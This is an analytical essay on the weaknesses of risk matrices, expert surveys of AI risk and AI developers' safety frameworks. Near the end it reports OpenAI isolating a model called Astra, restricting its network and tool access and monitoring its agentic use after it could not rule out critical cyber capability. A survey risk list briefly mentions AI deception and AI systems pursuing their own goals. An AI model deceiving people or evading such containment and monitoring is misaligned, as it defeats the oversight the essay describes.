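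An assessor can be confident that 3 is too high only after nearly ruling out the top level, because a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected loss of $100 million, the same as the loss at level 3. The limits on what the memo tool can do justify a much smaller probability than that, but the limits on an agent with access to a national grid may not. Without data, people are not good at telling one chance in 10,000 from one in a million.

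### Cox's results

The other limitations that Cox found apply even when the assessor knows every probability and loss exactly. He calls a matrix's tendency to give identical ratings to very different risks "range compression". Each middle likelihood level on the power company's grid spans a factor of 5. If each severity level covers a hundredfold range of losses, the expected losses of two risks in the same cell can differ by up to a factor of 500. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%.

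Cox also worked out how a designer should colour the cells. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one, where the size of a risk is its probability times its loss. This means that no red cell can share an edge with a green one. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a greater loss has to go with a smaller probability, but the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. A curve through the middle of a shared edge therefore cuts through both cells, so some risks in the green cell are larger than some in the red cell.

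The bottom row cannot contain a red cell either, because the lowest likelihood level includes probabilities so close to zero that the risk is negligible however large the loss. The left-hand column cannot contain one for a similar reason, since the lowest severity level includes losses so small that the risk is negligible even if they are certain.

Cox also required that a small increase in both likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red, and that risks of equal size should share a colour as far as possible, at least at the red and green extremes. Together these requirements leave only one way to colour a three-by-three grid in three colours. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

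Yellow is therefore the colour for cells that cannot consistently be red or green, and readers learn little from it even when the assessor knows the exact likelihood and loss. Suppose likelihood runs from 0 to 100% and losses from zero to $100 million, with each axis divided into thirds. A 35% chance of losing $35 million is yellow, and a 30% chance of losing $95 million is green. The expected losses are about $12 million and $28.5 million, so the green risk is more than twice as large. The colours reliably show which of two risks is larger only when one is red and the other is green. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, about 12% of random pairs contain one of each.

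The green bottom row gives the least likely catastrophes the same colour as trivial risks, which is a problem for anyone worried about tail risk. A designer might reasonably make the rare-but-catastrophic corner red as a precaution, but some red risks will then be smaller than some green ones, so the colours will no longer rank risks by size.

These results assume that each risk has one exact probability and one exact loss. When a reader of the blog Eight to Late objected that both are really distributions, the blog's author agreed and replied that the theorem applies to people who define risk by a simple formula. The assumption makes the grid look better than it is. The outcomes for the power company's agent fall in at least three cells, and no rule for colouring cells determines which one to use.

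Cox showed that a matrix can rank risks less accurately than a coin toss would. Whether it does depends on how likelihood and severity vary together. For example, a two-by-two grid might divide likelihood at 50% and loss at $50 million. Risks below both lines are "low", risks above both are "high", and the rest are "medium". Suppose a company's more probable risks are also milder, with the percentage chance and the loss in millions of dollars always adding up to 75.

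| Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |
| 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

Every "low" risk that fits this pattern has an expected loss of at least $12.5 million, and every "medium" risk has an expected loss of less than that. So whenever two of these risks have different ratings, the ratings put them in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

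The result does not hold when the more probable risks are also the more severe ones, because most of them then lie along the diagonal from "low" to "high" and the colours rank them fairly well. In a passage of his paper that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful in that case, but warns that the opposite pattern may be common in practice. It is likely to be common in AI risk tables, which may list wrong answers that occur every day beside a loss of control that has never happened. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) warn in *High impact low probability events* that, for disasters in general, a simple combination of impact and probability can put a rare catastrophe on the same level as a frequent minor event, although the catastrophe is much more harmful and much more uncertain.

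### Communication and triage

People defend matrices mostly on practical grounds. Talbot (2018) accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a ‘one size fits all’ approach*, attribute the popularity of matrices in industry partly to their apparent simplicity and transparency. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a matrix as a screening tool that can help staff decide which risks to treat first and which they need not consider further for now.

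Some evidence supports the defence that matrices help communicate risk. Sutherland and colleagues compared matrices with short written descriptions of the same risks, and the text generally did worse than at least one of the matrix designs. The differences were mostly very small, and the text described only one or two risks. A matrix may help more when a reader has to compare thirty.

Triage requires the rough ranking to be right at the extremes, but Cox writes that the common belief that matrices at least draw attention to the most serious problems is "not necessarily justified". Talbot later replied that Cox chose poor examples. Talbot points out that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper defines its levels badly, and that the paper groups probabilities without describing what the levels mean. Better definitions are possible. The Eight to Late reader who objected that probabilities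 and losses are really distributions worked on crewed spaceflight, and described a programme that defines all five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk, such as the propulsion system.

Clear definitions should reduce disagreement about what "serious" or "unlikely" means. They cannot prevent range compression, because any level wide enough to be useful covers many different losses. They also don't settle which of several possible outcomes an assessor should rate. The case for using a matrix for triage is strongest when the matrix is a quick first pass, the risks are familiar, and someone will review every risk rated in the middle. It is much weaker when the colour is the final result. A risk rated 3 because nobody knows anything about it will often be yellow, so it will be investigated after every red risk, even though investigation is what it needs most.

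*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This would keep the information lost when a range is reduced to one cell, but it would require much more from the people who fill in the form.

### The UK register and its reasonable worst case

The UK register partly addresses the problem of choosing a scenario. For every risk, officials write a "reasonable worst case scenario" and rate that. According to the guidance, in a document on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's website (2024), the scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event, based on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. This is meant to avoid comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the likelihood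 score is the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. For malicious risks such as cyberattacks, officials first combine three parameters into a single percentage.

This convention is better than letting each assessor decide. At the power company, it would rule out rating the brief local outage. It would also discourage assessors from averaging a mild outcome and a terrible one into a moderate outcome that nobody expects. But it doesn't settle whether to rate the regional blackout or the national one. The score is 4 if the national blackout counts as plausible and 9 if it doesn't. Considering a worse outcome therefore makes the risk look smaller, because the likelihood level falls by more than the severity level rises.

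The choice of a reasonable worst-case scenario depends on what people regard as reasonable. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, says that its scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely and that they leave out extreme or implausible variations. *Science and policy in extremis*, an account of Britain's early response to COVID-19, explains that the government's scientific advisers called a scenario "reasonable" if they regarded it as a serious possibility, and "worst-case" if it was at the pessimistic end of those possibilities. This excluded anything they did not take seriously, which for some risks may account for most of the expected harm.

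Officials can check their sense of what is plausible against records of past floods and epidemics. Few such records exist for advanced AI, so two well-informed teams could follow the guidance faithfully and choose very different scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single frontier AI risk may involve many scenarios that affect one another, with none dominant, and that it is unclear how to express them in one measure.

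Grouping risks together can have a similar effect. The Record reported that an earlier edition of the register gave cyberattacks on different infrastructure sectors a single impact rating of "moderate". The register listed a total failure of the electricity transmission system separately, as "catastrophic", which was sensible because the worst case would cut off every consumer without a backup generator at once. But the "moderate" entry still covered several sectors, and its position on the grid did not show how much the impact differed between them.

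### How people read the matrix

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments, with 2,699 people in total, to test how well members of the public understand a matrix modelled on the UK register. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered easy questions, such as how likely risk A was. They then answered 18 harder questions that depended on knowing that each level was a multiple of the one below. One asked which of two risks' likelihood had been reduced more.

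People could read the grid but struggled to compare risks on it. In the first experiment, those with a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 6.8 of the 8 easy questions, but only 7.6 of the 18 harder ones. Those with square-celled matrices did no better. People using a design whose cells grew larger towards the top right scored 7.75, a small but statistically significant improvement on the 7.21 scored by those given the written description.

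In the second experiment, some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw the same levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times greater than the one before. On average, the first group answered 7.61 of the harder questions correctly and the second group answered 10.39. Part of this gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the second group could answer from the axis. The gain remained large when the researchers left those questions out.

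This suggests that many people treat the steps from 1 to 5 as equal even after being told otherwise. Averaging the ratings involves the same mistake. The new labels would make the problem easier to notice. The average of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 is about 156, which is above the fourth level, so someone who averaged them could no longer mistake complete uncertainty for the middle level. But the labels would not stop an assessor from ticking the middle box, and Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that a number like 625 can make a rough judgement look precise.

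According to the Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, the 2020 edition of the register adopted the design with growing cells. The evidence was much stronger for the new labels than for the new shape, whose results did not differ significantly from the standard grid's in either experiment. Neither change is certain to help professionals, because only 359 of the 1,260 participants in one analysis were familiar with matrices, and they did comparatively well with the standard design.

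The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that includes several of the same researchers, also describes studies in which people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, even when a different action was numerically better. People who were good with numbers, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work, were the most likely to do this. On the power company's grid, reducing a score from 12 to 5 would leave a risk yellow, while reducing it from 5 to 4 would turn it green. *Color and Risk Evaluation* warns that colours may be arbitrary when a matrix has no clear numerical cut-offs between its categories. The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

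Neither of the two main experiments tested whether readers understand the reasonable worst case. Someone who doesn't know the convention could read a cell and either underestimate or overestimate the risk. If the power company rated the regional blackout, its entry would show a 3% chance and a loss of $100 million. A reader might take 3% to be the chance of any failure, when that chance is about 33%, and worry too little. Or they might take $100 million to be the cost of a typical failure, when that cost is nearer $1 million, and worry too much.

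## What happens when experts are asked to rate AI risks

A risk matrix records only one level of severity for each risk, but expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists, can record more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts how likely every level of severity was for 24 AI risks, ranging from scams to weapons. The answers kept a lot of information that a single rating would have lost, although averaging them loses much of it again.

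### The 2026 Delphi study

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from one another with less pressure to agree with the most eminent expert. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review found 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

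For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Each expert did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The scale covered ten kinds of harm.

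| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
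| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, which displays the results.

Saeri and colleagues decided against asking experts for a single category because that would have hidden each expert's uncertainty and the differences in how experts saw the range of possible harms. For example, one participant gave 70 points to "substantial" and 30 to "severe" for discrimination by AI systems. On a form with one box, that person would probably have ticked 3 ("substantial"), the same answer as someone who was certain of 3 and someone who had no idea.

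The scale is rough. After a pilot, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap below the threshold, so a loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels. The researchers also accept that harms in different columns may not be equally severe at the same level, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

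### What the mean severity leaves out

To rank the risks, the researchers reduced each set of probabilities to a mean. In a worked example from MIT FutureTech's interactive chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, levels 1 to 5 have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Multiplying each level by its probability gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean of 2.55. These five risks had the highest means under business as usual.

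| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends the harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Both have a mean of 3.49, although the experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 30% more likely.

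The means are equal only because the experts expected milder harm from dangerous capabilities if there is no catastrophe. Without the catastrophic level, the average severity is about 3.08 for dangerous capabilities, 3.19 for competitive dynamics and 3.21 for false information. So dangerous capabilities is at the top of the ranking because of its probability of catastrophe. False information scores only 0.05 less than dangerous capabilities, a difference that most readers would ignore, but its probability of catastrophe is 40% lower. As in the power company's matrix, each level stands for a dollar loss about 100 times larger than the level below, so averaging the levels hides most of what matters for expected loss.

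Mean severity also understates what safeguards might achieve. When experts assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the probability they gave to a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from about 17% to 7%. No risk's mean severity fell by more than 0.53, so the mean for competitive dynamics fell by at most 15%.

The interactive chart adds a second measure, the probability of harm that is "substantial" or worse. MIT FutureTech describes this as the tail probability, but it includes a loss of $1 million. Three quite different risks could appear at the same point on the chart.

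| Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | 35% | 5% | 10% |

All three have a mean of 2.55 and a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse. The heatmap is more useful here because it shows the experts' average for each of the five levels.

The confidence intervals describe how much an average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. If the groups of raters were independent, the gap of 4.9 points between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would have an interval from about −2 to 12, so it could be due to who happened to take part. The gap of 8.7 points between dangerous capabilities and false information would have an interval from about 2 to 15, so it is harder to explain that way. These intervals don't measure how much the experts know, and they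 would get narrower if another thousand equally uninformed people took part.

### Median and mean in a divided group

The median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle of the scale, but Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

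The published intervals show roughly how much the raters disagreed. The interval for dangerous capabilities, which had 120 raters, implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, which is more than the average itself. If answers had typically been within about 5 points of the average, the interval would have run from about 20.6% to 22.4%. Because nobody can answer less than zero, a 26-point standard deviation suggests many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, if a fifth of the raters had said 75% and the rest 8%, the average would have been about 21%, with an interval close to the published one. The median would have been 8%, and nobody would have given an answer near the average.

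Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one, and the choice of formula matters most when people disagree about a rare event. Suppose 60% of a group of experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and 40% put it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, while the mean is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.06%, about 80 times as high. The next table shows how each changes when the experts' answers change.

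| Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% say 0.1%, 40% say 20% | 0.1% | 8.06% |
| 60% say 0.1%, 40% say 90% | 0.1% | 36.06% |
| 40% say 0.1%, 60% say 20% | 20% | 12.04% |

The median is a poor summary of tail risk because almost half of the experts could expect a disaster without affecting it. It can also jump by a factor of 200 when a few people change sides. The mean is a better basis for estimating expected harm if nobody can tell which experts are right. Someone who gives each of them an equal chance of being right should act as if the probability were 8.06%.

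The median protects against bad answers. If one expert in 20 misreads the question and enters 90%, the mean can rise by up to 4.5 percentage points, while the median usually changes very little. If 60% of the experts say 0.1% and 40% say 20%, the mean is about 8% and averaging their odds geometrically gives about 0.9%, but nobody in the group believes either figure. On a scale whose middle level covers 5% to 20%, the mean would count as a 3, even though most of the experts would have chosen 1. Reporting the 60/40 split and the two answers takes one line and avoids the problem.

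### Uncertainty within and between experts

Even the full set of averaged probabilities can't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. If 100 experts are all unsure how severe the harm will be and each give 20 points to every level, the average is 20% per level. The average is the same if they split into five camps of 20, each certain of a different level.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured each expert's own uncertainty separately from the disagreement between experts. The panel, known as LEAP, is a Forecasting Research Institute project that repeatedly asks the same experts about the future of AI. Across all the questions, each of the two accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts.

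Suppose one expert thinks a harm is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 3, and another thinks it is equally likely to be at level 3 or level 5. Each expert's own answers have a variance of 1. The experts' averages, 2 and 4, also have a variance of 1, so the total variance of 2 is split evenly between each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Pooling the answers gives a mean of 3, which is neither expert's average.

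A survey that collects only a best guess from each expert therefore misses about half of the uncertainty, and so does an interview with one expert who gives a careful range. If experts disagree, it may help to find out which assumptions divide them, whereas if each of them is unsure, they probably need more evidence. But the even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty is an average over many questions about AI, and the proportions could be quite different for rare catastrophes. The range of answers on dangerous capabilities suggests that disagreement matters a lot there.

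*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same experts again may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise and to identify which of them respond best to new evidence.

### Agreement at the extremes

The Delphi experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They chose a point on a five-point scale or ticked "Don't know", so an expert with no opinion did not have to choose the midpoint, 3. Saeri and colleagues describe no such option for severity, where an expert who had agreed to rate a risk had to allocate all 100 points.

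Experts agreed much more often at the top of the vulnerability scale than in the middle. The researchers counted a group's rating for a risk as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

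Part of this difference comes from how medians work. A median of 5 requires at least half of the experts to answer 5, which almost satisfies the second condition. A median of 3 can occur when very few experts answer 3. If 45% choose 1 or 2, 10% choose 3 and 45% choose 4 or 5, the median is still 3. A group can also fail the 60% rule without being deeply split, for example if 55% choose 3 and the rest choose 2 or 4. Still, a reader who sees "moderately vulnerable" should check the individual answers before assuming that the experts thought so.

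The experts' comments suggest other ways to arrive at a middle rating. The study defined vulnerability as exposure to a risk combined with sensitivity to its effects. One participant argued that attacks on AI systems would harm users, but that developers and the companies running the systems were the ones exposed. Someone who thinks a group has high exposure and low sensitivity, or the reverse, could reasonably choose 3, and the rating would not show why.

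Responsibility ratings can also combine different moral views. People may disagree about whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI agents do, partly because they attach different amounts of blame to indirect causes. Saeri and colleagues describe such disagreements as largely normative, or about what ought to be the case, and do not expect more data to settle them. A "don't know" box would not help much either, because the experts do have opinions.

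Some experts, but not all, changed their ratings after seeing other people's answers. One changed a rating for schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable after reading the comments, citing among other reasons their sensitive student records and widely varying technical resources. Another kept an unusually high rating for the property sector because scams there were already common. Experts may agree after three rounds because they have learned from each other or because they want to fit in, and their written reasons are the best available evidence of which it was.

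### AI welfare

One of the 24 risks was that people might mistreat AI systems that are capable of suffering, and 48 experts said they knew enough to rate it. None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale applied to AI systems themselves. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and to "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Their comments showed that they found this hard, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement of how important the risk was.

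The vulnerability questions had a similar problem, because they listed only people and human institutions as potentially vulnerable groups. One expert gave nearly every group the lowest rating but rated developers higher, who would be "vulnerable" to the responsibility of having created a conscious being. On the responsibility questions, experts disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans.

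AI welfare received low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main figures, put the data in the supplement, and warned readers not to conclude that experts thought it unimportant. This was sensible because a low bar on a chart beside 23 others would have looked like reassurance. Here, confusion about the question led to low ratings instead of middle ones. But the paper's headline finding, that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, still includes AI welfare and needs the same warning.

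The scale would have recorded some views poorly even if the expert had understood the question perfectly. One participant was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nothing, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might cause far more suffering than all factory farming has. Those beliefs give a mean severity of 1.00 to two decimal places. The top level also has no upper limit, so a disaster many times worse than a million deaths gets the same 5 as one that just passes the threshold.

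### Drift towards equal shares

The number of levels on a form may affect how people divide 100 points. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities tend towards equal shares for the options a question lists, an effect called partition dependence. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities, as the principle of indifference recommends, and then adjust them too little for what they know. In the Delphi study, equal shares would put 20% on each level, including "catastrophic".

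An earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich showed that a small change in wording can change people's probability estimates. Some people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across questions of this kind, 49% of people given the second type of wording answered with exactly an equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those given the first.

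The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate, people who saw one wording gave a median chance of success of 40%, and those who saw the other gave 23%. The experiments were small, but Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of them with 603 Americans and mostly reproduced the results. The effects were weaker than in the original experiments, and one question and a betting task did not consistently support the finding.

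Fox and Clemen found that the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that asking for a lower and an upper probability doesn't remove it either.

To see how much the drift could matter for a rare event, we can model an expert's answer as a weighted average of their real belief and the equal share of 20%.

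| Real belief about catastrophe | Answer with a weight of 25% on equal shares | Answer with a weight of 50% on equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 25% |

The first two experts differ by a factor of 10, but their answers are almost identical. With a weight of 25%, even an expert who thought a catastrophe was impossible would give it 5 points. This could help explain why every risk in the Delphi study had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic mitigations. If so, ignorance was recorded in the tail, where it makes a risk look larger, whereas ignorance recorded as a single 3 may make it look smaller.

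This hypothesis is untested, and the published figures give some reasons to doubt that it explains everything. The averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks were slightly above 20%, which a pull towards 20% cannot explain. The wide spread of answers also suggests that many experts did not stay close to equal shares. The experts were also rating subjects they knew, which should weaken the bias, although someone can know a lot about how AI models work without knowing how often they will cause a million deaths.

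Saeri and colleagues gave everyone the same five levels, so their design cannot measure how the number of levels affects the answers. A researcher could test this by giving a random half of the experts a sixth level, with "catastrophic" split at 100 million deaths. An expert who gave every level an equal share would then put 33%, instead of 20%, on outcomes with more than a million deaths. If the experts with six levels gave these outcomes a clearly higher total, part of the answer would be due to the form. An easier first step would be to look in the study's public data for people who entered 20 for every level.

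Some researchers try to correct the bias after collecting the answers. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) model an answer as a weighted average of the expert's real belief, the effect of how the options are divided, and the expert's answers to earlier questions. They found that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Earlier answers may also have influenced responses in the Delphi study, because its later rounds began with the experts' previous answers already filled in.

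### Comparing the Delphi with forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete or collaborate to predict future events, have produced much lower figures for AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, compared with 21.5% from their own experts for dangerous capabilities alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one of their sources, a project that brought together 22 forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the danger.

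The tournament estimates concern a far larger disaster. Saeri and colleagues point out that their own threshold for a catastrophe is one million deaths, while the tournament's was about 800 million. One person could consistently believe both sets of figures. Suppose the probability someone assigns falls with the square root of the death toll, so that a toll 100 times larger is 10 times less likely. A 10% chance of at least a million deaths then implies a 0.35% chance of at least 800 million. If the probability is instead inversely proportional to the toll, the second figure is about 0.01%. No data exist to show which pattern fits AI.

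The Delphi threshold for catastrophe is also lower than it looks, because it did not require any deaths. One expert wrote that scams already cost about $10 billion a year in Australia alone, and doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. On that reading, ordinary losses from false information can add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm that involves AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Two people with the same beliefs about the future could answer these questions differently and therefore choose different levels.

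The choice of participants may also explain some of the gap. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They accept that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) do. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. But superforecasters usually earn their records on questions that resolve within a few years and have some precedent, so those records are limited evidence of how well they can predict events that have never happened.

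For a lower threshold, the researchers compare their results with those on forecasting websites and find them consistent "within an order of magnitude". The question they cite was about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is also a different event. Estimates of 2% and 20% would meet this standard of agreement but can lead to different decisions.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, and they report that 18 of the 24 risks reach that level. They add in a footnote that the figures summarise beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. However, a heading in the public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents the 10% chance as a property of the risks, although the surrounding text attributes the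 judgement to experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after a critic found an error in how it treated one question. Respondents to that question had to predict other people's judgements rather than give their own probability of an event.

A more direct way to compare figures is to ask the same people about disasters of different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the ninth wave of LEAP, introduced in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, a smaller AI disaster, and losses from cybercrime. Answers like these can show how quickly each person's probability falls as the harm grows, which a single figure for "catastrophe"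 cannot.

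## How AI developers' safety frameworks treat what tests cannot settle

A developer has to decide whether to release a finished model, whereas a survey can simply report that experts disagree. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can attack well-defended computer systems on its own. In testing, a new model solves nine of 20 hacking tasks. Real targets are harder than these tasks, so the model may fall well short of the threshold. But the testers had only two weeks, and a determined attacker might get it to do much more.

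When tests cannot settle how capable a model is, its developer could grade the ability as "medium". It could instead follow a "cannot rule out" rule and apply stronger safeguards until evidence shows that the model doesn't need them, or release the model based on a written argument that the risk is low. OpenAI began with grades, and in 2026 it slowed work on a model because it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic has come to rely more on written arguments.

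### What "medium" decided at OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. In cybersecurity, a medium-risk model would make attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time key tasks took. A high-risk model could develop attacks on well-defended targets without human help, and a critical-risk model could do so for every piece of software. OpenAI planned to grade each model before and after adding safety measures. It would release a model only if the second grade was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that grade was "high" or lower.

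"Medium" is not the midpoint of a four-level scale. OpenAI could release models graded low or medium, so the boundary between those two grades mattered little, and the one between medium and high decided whether a product went on sale. If OpenAI's testers had graded the model that solved nine of 20 tasks, "medium" would have allowed a launch, while "high" would have blocked it until more safety measures lowered the grade. A tester with no firm view would have had a strong reason to choose "medium", like the tester who writes 3 because a 5 would delay the launch.

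OpenAI's framework partly guarded against this. OpenAI promised to test versions of each model without safety measures and with extra training for misuse, so that the results would come close to the worst case it knew of. It also treated a forecast of "high" risk as seriously as a test result. But someone still had to pick a level, and OpenAI called its estimates of the levels from "medium" upwards "speculative". A model graded "medium" because the tests were crude would have received the same permission as one graded "medium" after months of good tests.

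OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that these levels "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. Two thresholds remain, High and Critical. Under the commitments in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

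This removed a word that could hide ignorance, but a model below High might still have failed every test or never have been tested well. The 2025 framework partly addresses this problem. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test results and can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. A panel that does not know the answer can therefore postpone it instead of choosing a level.

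OpenAI also accepts that a single round of tests gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A lower bound can confirm that a model has crossed a threshold but can't rule it out. The model that solved nine tasks might solve 14 if another team tested it. Yet the panel may conclude that a model is below High if its automated test scores stay under levels chosen beforehand. That conclusion depends on a guess about how much more other people could get the model to do, and the final classification doesn't show how good the guess was.

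The definition of a critical cyber risk also changed, from a model that could attack "all software projects" in 2023 to one that could attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" in 2025. Under the old wording, a single program that resisted attack would have kept even a very dangerous model below that part of the threshold, and no company can test every program. Testers could find out whether a model meets the new definition.

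### OpenAI could not rule it out

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The "cannot rule out" finding let OpenAI admit that it didn't know whether Astra was High or Critical and act on the worse possibility, whereas a grade would have forced it to choose between them that night. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber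 capabilities* (2026) describes a slower schedule and more tests before any release.

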